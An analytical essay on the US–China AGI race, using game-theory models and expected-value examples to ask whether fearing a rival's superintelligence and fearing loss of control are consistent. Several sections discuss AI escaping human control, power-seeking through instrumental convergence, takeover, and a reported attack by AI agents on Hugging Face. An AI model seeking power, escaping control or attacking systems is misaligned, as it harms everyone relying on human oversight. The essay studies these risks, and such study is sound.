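The comparison works only if somebody is going to deploy AGI now. Tan describes the model as a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. He also assumes that longer safety research makes alignment more likely, but he compares deploying first with deploying second at a single moment, when the chance of alignment is the same for both. Waiting therefore adds no safety in that comparison. If one country's delay leads the other to delay, both have more time for research, and the severity of a catastrophe matters again.

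Tan also assumes that the two countries would lose equally from a catastrophe and, in the basic model, that they are equally careful. Tan relaxes the second assumption by supposing that a country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. That country then has an additional reason to go first, which grows with the loss a catastrophe would cause. In the example, believing that the rival's chance of alignment is 65% instead of 70% halves the value at which a country starts to race, from about 1.4 to 0.7. Both countries can believe they are the safer one, although at least one must be wrong. By the same arithmetic, a country that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to let the rival go first.

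### What a warning shot would change

People who expect governments to eventually cooperate often hope for a "warning shot", an AI disaster that falls short of extinction but is bad enough to change minds. Tan predicts that a warning shot would do little by itself, because it would mainly raise people's estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, and that estimate cancels out. It could even speed up the race if each side thought itself the safer one. It would slow the race only if it led governments to change what countries gain by winning or lose by deploying unsafe systems.

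That conclusion is too strong even within his model. A disaster would probably also teach people that alignment is harder than they had thought, and the chance of alignment affects whether racing is worthwhile. If officials lowered their estimate of that chance from 70% to 35%, AGI would have to be worth about 2.9 instead of 1.4 before they would race for it, because they would be less likely to get its benefits. A warning shot could also make each country think the other was more willing to stop, which matters a great deal in models where both can stop together.

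Tan proposes that developers put down a large deposit before deploying AGI and lose it if the system has no independent safety certificate. To make a country as cautious as the planner, the penalty would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost one country, a sum he concedes nobody could pay. A smaller penalty would still help, but it's hard to see who would collect it from America or China, so the idea suits companies better than governments.

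### When both sides prefer to hold back

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models an earlier decision, in which two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If the countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c.

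Accelerating against a country that holds back raises the expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate if it expects the other to hold back. In the following table, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, so the gain is 20.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
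|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If accelerating carries a penalty of 10, it is the better choice whatever the other country does. If the penalty is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 60 by also holding back and only 50 by accelerating.

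In this model, the loss from a catastrophe, c, still cancels out when a country is sure its rival will accelerate. The country suffers c whatever it does, so it gains 20 by accelerating too, even if c is enormous. Tan's result describes this situation. If the country thinks its rival might hold back, it can still avoid the loss, so the size of the catastrophe matters to its decision.

A country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival also holds back is greater than 20/c, where c measures how bad the catastrophe would be. That chance must be above 67% when c is 30, but only above 10% when c is 200. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, two countries that hardly trust each other can therefore both have reason to hold back, provided that neither is certain the other will race.

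Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way. They recognise that real governments may not, and the difference could be decisive. Suppose America rates the danger at 30 and China rates it at 10. China will accelerate whatever America does. If America knows this, it will accelerate too, even though it would have preferred both countries to hold back. America would therefore gain by sharing evidence with China that superintelligence is hard to control. The same applies to China if its officials are more worried than America's.

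Restraint is also harder to maintain when AGI is close. In another version of the RAND model, the countries choose their pace repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. That threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and a careful pace brings better returns in the meantime. Once AGI might arrive in the next round, a country that accelerates first may win before its rival can punish it.

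### When one country is ahead

Countries in the RAND model are equally capable. Roussel and colleagues let one lead the other, and find four possible situations.

| Situation | Leader | Follower | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Losing control seems so costly that racing offers neither side a worthwhile gain |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the follower to | Pauses if it expects the leader to | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will exploit it |
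| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway; the follower sees a chance to overtake it |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, especially when they are almost level |

A large lead can therefore help the leader to pause, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower will pause too. In Subversion, the leader's caution gives the follower its chance. A policy that widened America's lead might move the two countries out of Preemption but leave China as the reckless one.

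A joint pause also becomes more likely if the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Greater uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence has the same effect, because neither country can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. So officials who claim that superintelligence is certain, close and decisive are describing the conditions that make a pause hardest to achieve.

Roussel and colleagues believe that people increasingly see losing control as very harmful, and that this makes a moratorium more plausible. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition and is affiliated with two of the paper's authors, although a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. But the model depends on what the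 two governments believe, and a poll of Americans provides little evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

### The threat of sabotage

Officials with a "Better dead than Red" attitude have no reason to hold back in any of these models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns against that attitude and proposes a different reason for restraint, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. Even an official who wasn't afraid of losing control might see no point in racing if a rival would wreck the project before it finished.

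The RAND table shows how this could work. With a shared cost of 10, a country gains 10 by accelerating alone. Suppose sabotage would return both countries to the baseline pace and destroy equipment worth 30 to the country that accelerated. A chance of successful sabotage above 25% would then deter that country from accelerating. If sabotage only returned both countries to the baseline, it would have to be certain to succeed, because otherwise a country might gain by accelerating and would have nothing to lose.

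The threat is credible only if the rival can detect the acceleration in time and do serious damage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Among the critics they cite, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out changes the proposal would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. AI progress depends partly on ideas and software that a country can copy and hide, so destroying a data centre might delay the country by only a few months. Each side would also have to know what the other regarded as a bid for dominance, and ordinary commercial development could look much like one from outside.

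Sabotage might also become routine instead of just a threat. Root models the race between America and China as a single decision and finds that both countries choose sabotage, although cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Constant sabotage would slow AI development, which might leave more time for safety. It would also increase secrecy and suspicion, and an attack that damaged the systems developers use to monitor their AI could cause the accident everyone feared.

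### Preventive war

A country that can't sabotage its rival's project quietly might attack it openly. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But they give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine America or China attacking a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless.

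The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it had clear evidence that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war. Each side might be too confident of winning, since AI capabilities are hard to compare and a country might not know that its opponent had already broken into its computer systems.

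The temptation to attack depends on v. A country that lets its rival finish first can expect a value of (1 − r)v, where r is the rival's chance of losing control. If v is 0.7 and r is 30%, that is 0.49, so a war would have to turn out quite well to be better. If v is 0.1, it is only 0.07, and even a terrible war might look better. Leaders who tell the public that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction therefore give the rival a reason to expect an attack. The rival may respond by hiding its progress, preparing to strike first or trying to finish sooner.

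Rendall and colleagues observe that scepticism about superintelligence makes preventive war less likely but also leads governments to underestimate the risk of losing control. Persuading both governments that superintelligence is possible could make them more careful, but could make them more willing to fight if they heard only that it would bring world domination.

### Agreements that both sides can check

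Abraham and colleagues find that in every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. Verification helps by letting each country show that it is holding back. With a shared cost of 30, inspections that raised a country's confidence in its rival's restraint from 50% to 80% would change its best choice from accelerating to holding back. With a shared cost of 10, each country would accelerate even if it were certain that the other wouldn't, so an agreement would also have to make cheating less rewarding.

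Inspections that catch a cheater within weeks also leave it little time to build a lead before its rival responds. Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware, requiring independent safety audits, and requiring developers to be able to explain how their systems work. Monitoring hardware is probably the easiest, although inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing.

The finding that information can make a race more dangerous is a weak argument against inspections. The teams in that model have no agreement, so they can use what they learn only to decide how recklessly to compete. Under an agreement, the same information can show each side that it doesn't need to compete. The finding is more worrying if the agreement looks likely to collapse, because both countries would then know exactly how close they were.

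Tan expects verification to work best while AGI is some way off. A leader that can confirm its rival is years behind can stop worrying about being overtaken and spend more time on safety. When AGI is close, verification could instead increase the danger, because a country that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat. He calls this "breakout" instability.

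He proposes that the winner share the benefits of AGI with the loser. In his example with a catastrophe cost of 10, guaranteeing the loser about 43% of the benefit would make countries as cautious as the planner who counts both sides' losses. With an equal split, neither country would have any reason to deploy AGI merely to beat the other. Such a promise would reduce the fear of losing even if the two governments disliked each other.

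A winner with a decisive advantage could break a promise to share the money from AGI, and nobody could force it to pay. The money would also do little to reassure a country whose main fear was foreign rule. Joint control of the most powerful systems before anyone wins would be more convincing, although each country would have to let the other into its most secret projects. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might eventually make such agreements easier by helping to monitor arms control and enabling countries to make binding commitments. This would require AI that both countries trusted and that was capable enough to inspect their projects, and they would need it before either was close enough to superintelligence to prefer winning.

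## Whether the two judgements can be made consistent

Some critics doubt that one person can reasonably fear both a rival's superintelligence and loss of control, because each fear seems to require the other to be mistaken. If nobody can control superintelligence, a rival gains nothing by building it, whereas if people can control it, there is less reason to worry that one's own side would lose control.

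In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower progress and warned that AI could escape human control. Bauschard complains that when Amodei turned to China, he nevertheless assumed that the same systems would obediently serve governments in a familiar contest between states. Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in control of AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

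### Why uncertainty allows both fears

Someone who doesn't know whether people can control superintelligence can, without contradiction, give some probability to a rival controlling it and some to people losing control of it. Similarly, a farmer can worry about both drought and flood next summer, although the same field won't have both at once.

The chance that a rival controls a superintelligence and the chance that the builder loses control limit each other. Someone who thinks any builder has a 90% chance of losing control can't give rival control more than a 10% chance, even if the rival is certain to finish first. Speakers can also easily count the same events twice. Suppose China has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 40% chance of losing control if it does. It then has a 30% chance of directing a superintelligence and a 20% chance of losing control of one. A speaker who warns of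 a 50% chance of Chinese domination, and then adds a 20% chance of a Chinese accident, has included the accidents in both figures.

The right policy depends on who could keep control of a superintelligence they built, and nobody knows the answer. Any builder might be able to, or none, or only one that takes its time.

As in the earlier example, racing gives one's own side an 80% chance of finishing first, and restraint gives it 50%. If the rival always rushes, control holds in the patient world only when one's own side practises restraint and still finishes first.

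| World | Value of racing | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 + 0.2v | 0.5 + 0.5v |
| Hopeless | 0 | 0 |
| Patient | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose someone gives the easy world a 40% chance and the other two 30% each. Racing is then worth 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2v), or 0.32 + 0.08v. Restraint is worth 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5v) + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.35 + 0.2v. Racing has the higher expected value only if v is below −0.25, so this person should race only if they think rival control is considerably worse than losing control.

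Now suppose the easy world has a 60% chance, the hopeless world 30% and the patient world 10%. Racing is worth 0.48 + 0.12v and restraint 0.35 + 0.3v, so racing is better if v is below about 0.72. Many people who dislike the rival would put v below that.

The hopeless world had a 30% chance in both cases, and it has no effect on which policy is better because neither achieves anything there. With these chances of finishing first, racing is better when:

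chance of the patient world < 0.6 × (1 − v) × chance of the easy world

If v is 0.5, racing is better only if the patient world is less than 30% as likely as the easy one. The choice in this example depends on whether extra time would help, though people debating whether to race often argue about whether anyone can solve alignment at all.

Uncertainty can make the two judgements consistent, but it doesn't justify racing. A supporter of racing who takes loss of control seriously has to believe either that hurrying makes little difference to that risk or that rival control would be very bad. Many people who fear losing control think careful work would prevent it, so they should assign a substantial probability to the possibility that taking more time would help.

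Supporters of racing can also appeal to Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader would slow down near the end. With the 40%, 30% and 30% shares and v at 0.5, racing becomes the better policy if the leader has more than about a 38% chance of slowing down in time and still finishing first. The assumption that the rival always rushes also favours racing. If American restraint led China to take its time too, China could keep control in the patient world as well. With the 60%, 30% and 10% shares, the threshold for v would then fall from 0.72 to about 0.57.

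The extra time that safety work needs in the patient world can also vary widely. If it needs six more months, a country with a year's lead can do the work alone. If it needs twenty years, no lead is long enough, and for a country acting alone the patient world is as bad as the hopeless one. Only an agreement with the rival could provide that much time.

### When the case for racing undermines itself

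Uncertainty can't reconcile the two fears if the reasons for one change the size of the other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing has this problem. They accept two assumptions that supporters of racing need: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that both assumptions make a race more dangerous.

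The assumptions raise the risk of a preventive war, because a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a significant risk of this:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China wouldn't be racing to build it, and America would have lost its reason to hurry.
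- America might hide how far it had got. But construction, energy use and supply chains would probably give the project away.
- China might expect to win and so have no need to attack. But the race would then have to be extremely close, with no time left for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal American research, it can keep up and racing gains America little, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, according to which Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI, before the advantage became durable.

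The assumptions also imply a higher risk of losing control. A lead that grew slowly would probably never become decisive, because other countries would notice it and could copy the technology or interfere. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage must therefore also expect a sudden jump in capability, which brings the safety problems described earlier. In the three-world example, that person should assign a lower probability to the easy world.

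If America got past both dangers, it would still risk a takeover at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that its democracy would survive.

They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game in the RAND model. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore be good enough.

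Katzke and Futerman also think an agreement limited to superintelligence would be easier to check than most arms control. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections usually reveal either too little to create trust or enough to expose military secrets. Governments would struggle to control AI in general because armies and businesses use much the same systems. But a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that outsiders could recognise, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed.

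### Replies to the trap

That last argument has weakened since the paper appeared in December 2024. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up progress across the industry by helping to build the next generation of AI. If companies reach superintelligence by improving the products they already sell, inspectors will have no separate project to look for. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that an agreement would be harder to enforce if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

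A supporter of racing could drop the assumption of a decisive advantage and argue only that a Chinese lead would do serious harm, as Anthropic does in its paper on 2028. This avoids the inconsistency but weakens the case for taking risks with control. If the rival can't overpower everyone else, its victory is less terrible, so v should be higher.

Supporters of a race could also say that China will start pursuing superintelligence later, and that America should finish before then. Katzke and Futerman are too quick to dismiss this argument, because a country can have a good reason to hurry before its opponent starts. But America would have to keep China uninterested while American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and the American president talked about winning.

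The argument also fails to show how much the danger rises. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. In the worked example with two countries, suppose a person starts with v at 0.7, which makes restraint the better policy, then lowers it to 0.2 after becoming convinced that superintelligence would bring a sudden decisive advantage. If they also raise their estimate of the chance that racing leads to loss of control from 30% to 40%, racing becomes the better policy. If they raise it to 45%, restraint is still better. Racing therefore isn't always self-defeating, but a person who lowers v without also raising the chance of losing control has left out part of what their new belief implies.

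The paper gives its own example in which building is the rational choice. America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. Katzke and Futerman suppose that American officials regard Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so the officials compare 10% with 20% and choose to build. That choice depends on v being 0. If China also had a 10% chance of losing control, and a world without superintelligence were as good as an American success, holding back would be better if v were above about 0.56.

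Some of the people who make the decision would not suffer from all three dangers. The end of democracy would be a disaster for American citizens, but a president who expected to command the superintelligence might see it as a benefit. Such a leader could value winning enough to turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether better alignment makes misuse more likely

In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that successful alignment brings its own danger. Some people might use aligned AGI to take control from everyone else, whereas misaligned AGI might itself take control from humanity. Control by a rival is one example of such misuse, and a terrorist attack or a coup by a company's own staff would be others. The charge of inconsistency assumes that successful alignment is good news, but on their view a person can consistently fear both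 aligned and misaligned AGI because each could lead to a different catastrophe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's fear of misaligned AGI depends on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would have the same reason to seek them. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that a moderate amount of power may serve most goals as well as an extreme amount, and that seizing control of humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far more capable than people. They add that more power would keep helping an AI with an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, though not one whose only goal was to have fun tonight.

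The other objection is that an AI may have no single goal and may instead act on a collection of habits that worked in training. They reply that anything worth calling AGI could plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful. The habits themselves could also include seeking power if that had often led to success. They accept that an AI without open-ended goals might be less inclined to take over, so some misaligned systems could be less dangerous than others.

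On misuse, they start from the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want, including dominating other people. They point out that this depends on whose goals the AI is aligned with. If developers aligned it with the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be nobody left to use it against. So alignment doesn't by definition lead to misuse.

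In practice they think the link is strong. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding answers that people, or other models, prefer. Someone else could use the same method to train a model to obey a dictator. The researchers who developed one version of this method, constitutional AI, acknowledged that it makes harmful systems easier to train. Anyone with enough access to a finished model can also remove its safeguards cheaply with a little more training. By contrast, someone who couldn't make an AGI follow instructions reliably could hardly use it to carry out a long plan.

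Some safety goals have the same double effect. Researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, but people can also redirect a corrigible system towards terrible ends. Making an AI less independent lowers the risk that it will take over but raises the risk that it will do whatever its user wants.

In the comparison with a rival, alignment research lowers r as well as p. Suppose a breakthrough halved both figures for racing in the worked example.

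| Outcome under racing | Before the breakthrough | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Own side directs superintelligence | 56% | 68% |
| Rival directs superintelligence | 12% | 16% |
| Loss of control | 32% | 16% |

The breakthrough makes rival control more likely, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would predict. But it still raises the expected value unless v is below −3, which would mean that rival control is far worse than losing control. If rivals were much more likely to finish first, the breakthrough would help them more, and a less extreme v would reverse the result.

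Safety research may also be responsible for little of the misuse. Customers want products that follow instructions, so companies would work on obedience even if nobody worried about extinction. Safety researchers may speed up that work only slightly.

A more hopeful reply is that developers could train AGI to resist misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that a highly capable system with that goal would usually succeed. This would help against terrorists and thieves but do little against a rival government, which could train its own system and has no reason to teach it to disobey.

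They also identify measures that lower both risks, such as reducing competition between developers, requiring outside assessments before release, and making companies liable for harm. A person who fears both outcomes can support these measures without first working out v. Publishing a model's parameters is harder to judge because it helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating, but also gives the model to people who would misuse it.

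### Amodei

Public figures rarely give the probabilities and values behind their positions, but their statements limit what these could be. A position is inconsistent if no set of probabilities and values is compatible with all of its claims. It is poorly supported if a compatible set exists but there is little reason to accept it. People often call an opponent's position inconsistent when they mean that it is poorly supported.

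Amodei's position fits the patient world. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* set out to map the dangers of powerful AI and begin a plan to defeat them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he saw a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage but wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much.

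In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, and he rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says developers can build it safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

These claims can all be true together. Bauschard's charge of contradiction also fails, because Amodei described misalignment and military domination as two different possible results of a Chinese lead and didn't claim that both would happen.

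His plan doesn't require a low v. As Bauschard describes it, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If slowing down that much gave America enough time and still left it an 80% chance of finishing first, the plan would be worth 0.56 + 0.08v, using the 40%, 30% and 30% shares. That is more than either racing or restraint is worth for every v up to 1.

The two commitments conflict if the lead is shorter than the time safety work takes. Suppose that work takes two years and China is six months behind. A rule against falling behind would require American companies to go ahead, while the promise to stop would require them not to. If the only alternative is a rival that is just as likely to lose control, going ahead has the higher expected value for anyone with v below 1, even when the chance of losing control is 90%. So a company following only the rule would never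 stop. Amodei would have to choose between his two commitments, unless China agreed to slow down too.

Anthropic's CEO wants an agreement with China on pacing AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his statement that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". But he also wants to restrict China's access to chips and keep the democratic lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. These aims are compatible, since countries have negotiated arms control while competing, but pursuing both makes agreement harder. China's foreign ministry called such warnings fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

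Timing is a bigger problem. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the internet. But he said that building a system strict enough to verify an agreement with China might take years, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report. If both estimates are right, an agreement with China would come too late for the first dangers, and America would have to rely on its lead.

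Some of his premises are also poorly supported. He wrote that American companies were "carefully preventing" the alignment risks that Chinese projects would run. In the same essay he described the attack by OpenAI's agents and admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but his essay doesn't show that they are preventing these risks.

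Bauschard's stronger objection is that Amodei imagines a technological revolution without a political one. Amodei fears losing control of AI that can advance beyond human understanding and improve its successors, but his example of Chinese domination is AI-driven drones, which are much more like ordinary weapons. China's government might lose control of the more powerful kind of AI, and with only better drones it would find lasting domination much harder to achieve.

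### Trump

Trump's remarks in September 2026 imply that p is close to 0. He told reporters in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He denied minimising the risks and predicted that AI would do much more good than bad. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

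Someone who believes the easy world is nearly certain should favour racing whenever v is below 1. "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that Trump's v is well below 1, so his public position is consistent.

It is also poorly supported, because he gave no reason for thinking that loss of control won't happen. He needs one, because if an AI is powerful enough to decide which country wins everything, as his slogan says, it might also be powerful enough to escape. A clever president could shut it down only if somebody noticed the danger and the AI couldn't prevent the shutdown. AP also reports that he said winning would help address the risks. That could be true if the winner used its lead for safety, but he didn't say that America would.

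His policies fit the slogan less well. He has allowed the chip sales described earlier and, NDTV reports, refrained from tougher measures against chip smuggling. A government that thought the winner of the AI race would win everything would be unlikely to help its rival get chips. He may be weighing AI against other interests, since China can restrict the rare earths that America needs for missiles and drones. But that would make AI one important contest among several, which implies a higher v than the slogan does.

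Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake America, but he accepted that safety measures were needed so that AI "doesn't run away", AP reports. He can consistently hold both views if he thinks modest precautions would be enough. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told AI companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. His advice is in tension with Trump's claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, but a disagreement between the two men doesn't make either of them inconsistent.

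### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give nearly all the probability to the hopeless world, at least with anything like present methods. Both p and r are then close to 1, so v and the winner's nationality have almost no effect.

The three-world example shows why people this pessimistic might still not want America to slow down on its own. Suppose the hopeless world has a 95% chance, the easy world 5% and the patient world none. Racing is then worth 0.04 + 0.01v and restraint 0.025 + 0.025v, both tiny because everyone very probably dies either way. Racing is slightly better for any v below 1.

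Stopping everyone is far better than either. Suppose a worldwide halt is worth 0.9, and a country that tries for one and fails is left with the value of restraint. Even with v at 0, a 2% chance of achieving the halt would justify trying. Yudkowsky's demands are consistent with this. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes his 2023 article in TIME, where he argued that governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a war and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. If a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, preventing it could justify even a considerable risk of war.

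Katzke and Futerman don't think an agreement would need such threats, because governments that understood the danger would not want to cheat. That is true only if every government believes the danger is real. A leader who believed what Trump said in September would expect to gain by breaking the agreement.

The weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's position is the confidence it requires. Evidence from present systems doesn't settle whether Soares's 77% or Carlsmith's 5% is closer to the truth. Someone who gave the hopeless world only half the probability, and split the rest between the easy and patient worlds, would again have to take v and the length of the lead into account.

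Amodei challenged one source of this confidence in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he described pessimists as relying on a hidden assumption that AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *on the adolescence of technology* replied that pessimists had argued carefully for this conclusion rather than assuming it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's answer about planning suggests that the dispute may matter less than either side thinks, since power could still be useful to an AI with many competing goals. But their answer supports a claim of substantial risk, well short of near-certainty.

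In a related warning reported by Știrile ProTV, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that a race between America and China could become equally dangerous whoever won. He may mean that either country would probably lose control, or that one would be more likely to lose control and the other more likely to abuse it. He favours international coordination, which makes sense on either reading.

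### Conditions for coherence

A person who holds both fears needs one set of probabilities to be consistent. The chance that China keeps control of a superintelligence it builds has to be the same when they warn of Chinese domination as when they warn of Chinese carelessness. The probabilities of all the outcomes, including a war and a future in which nobody builds superintelligence, have to add up to 100%. So someone who reads about a breakthrough in alignment and becomes less afraid of an escaped AI should become somewhat more afraid of what a rival could do with an obedient one.

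The two judgements also need the same scale of value. An official can't consistently count only Americans when judging rival control and all of humanity when judging extinction, or the reverse. The scale also has to stay the same from one rival to another. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Anyone who agrees with Compton must set v close to 1 even for one of the worst regimes in history, and so can't consistently accept a large risk of extinction to keep the Chinese Communist Party from winning.

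Both fears also have to meet the same standard of evidence. Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape or help a government rule the world. A person who dismisses the agents' attack on Hugging Face because they were far from superintelligent shouldn't treat today's facial recognition in Xinjiang as proof of permanent world tyranny. Likewise, someone who breaks one fear into steps should do the same for the other. The standard can be strict or loose, and applying it to both fears may still yield very different probabilities.

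The two judgements must also assume the same level of AI power. An AI that could find every missile submarine, design new weapons and outwit a nuclear-armed government would be very hard for its own developers to restrain, while one that engineers could easily switch off would probably be too weak to give anyone a decisive advantage. Someone could avoid this problem by assuming that China would win with narrower tools, such as drones and hacking programs that never pursue goals of their own. China might then easily keep control of its tools, but its opponents could also resist more easily, so this person should use a higher v than someone who expects China to have superintelligence.
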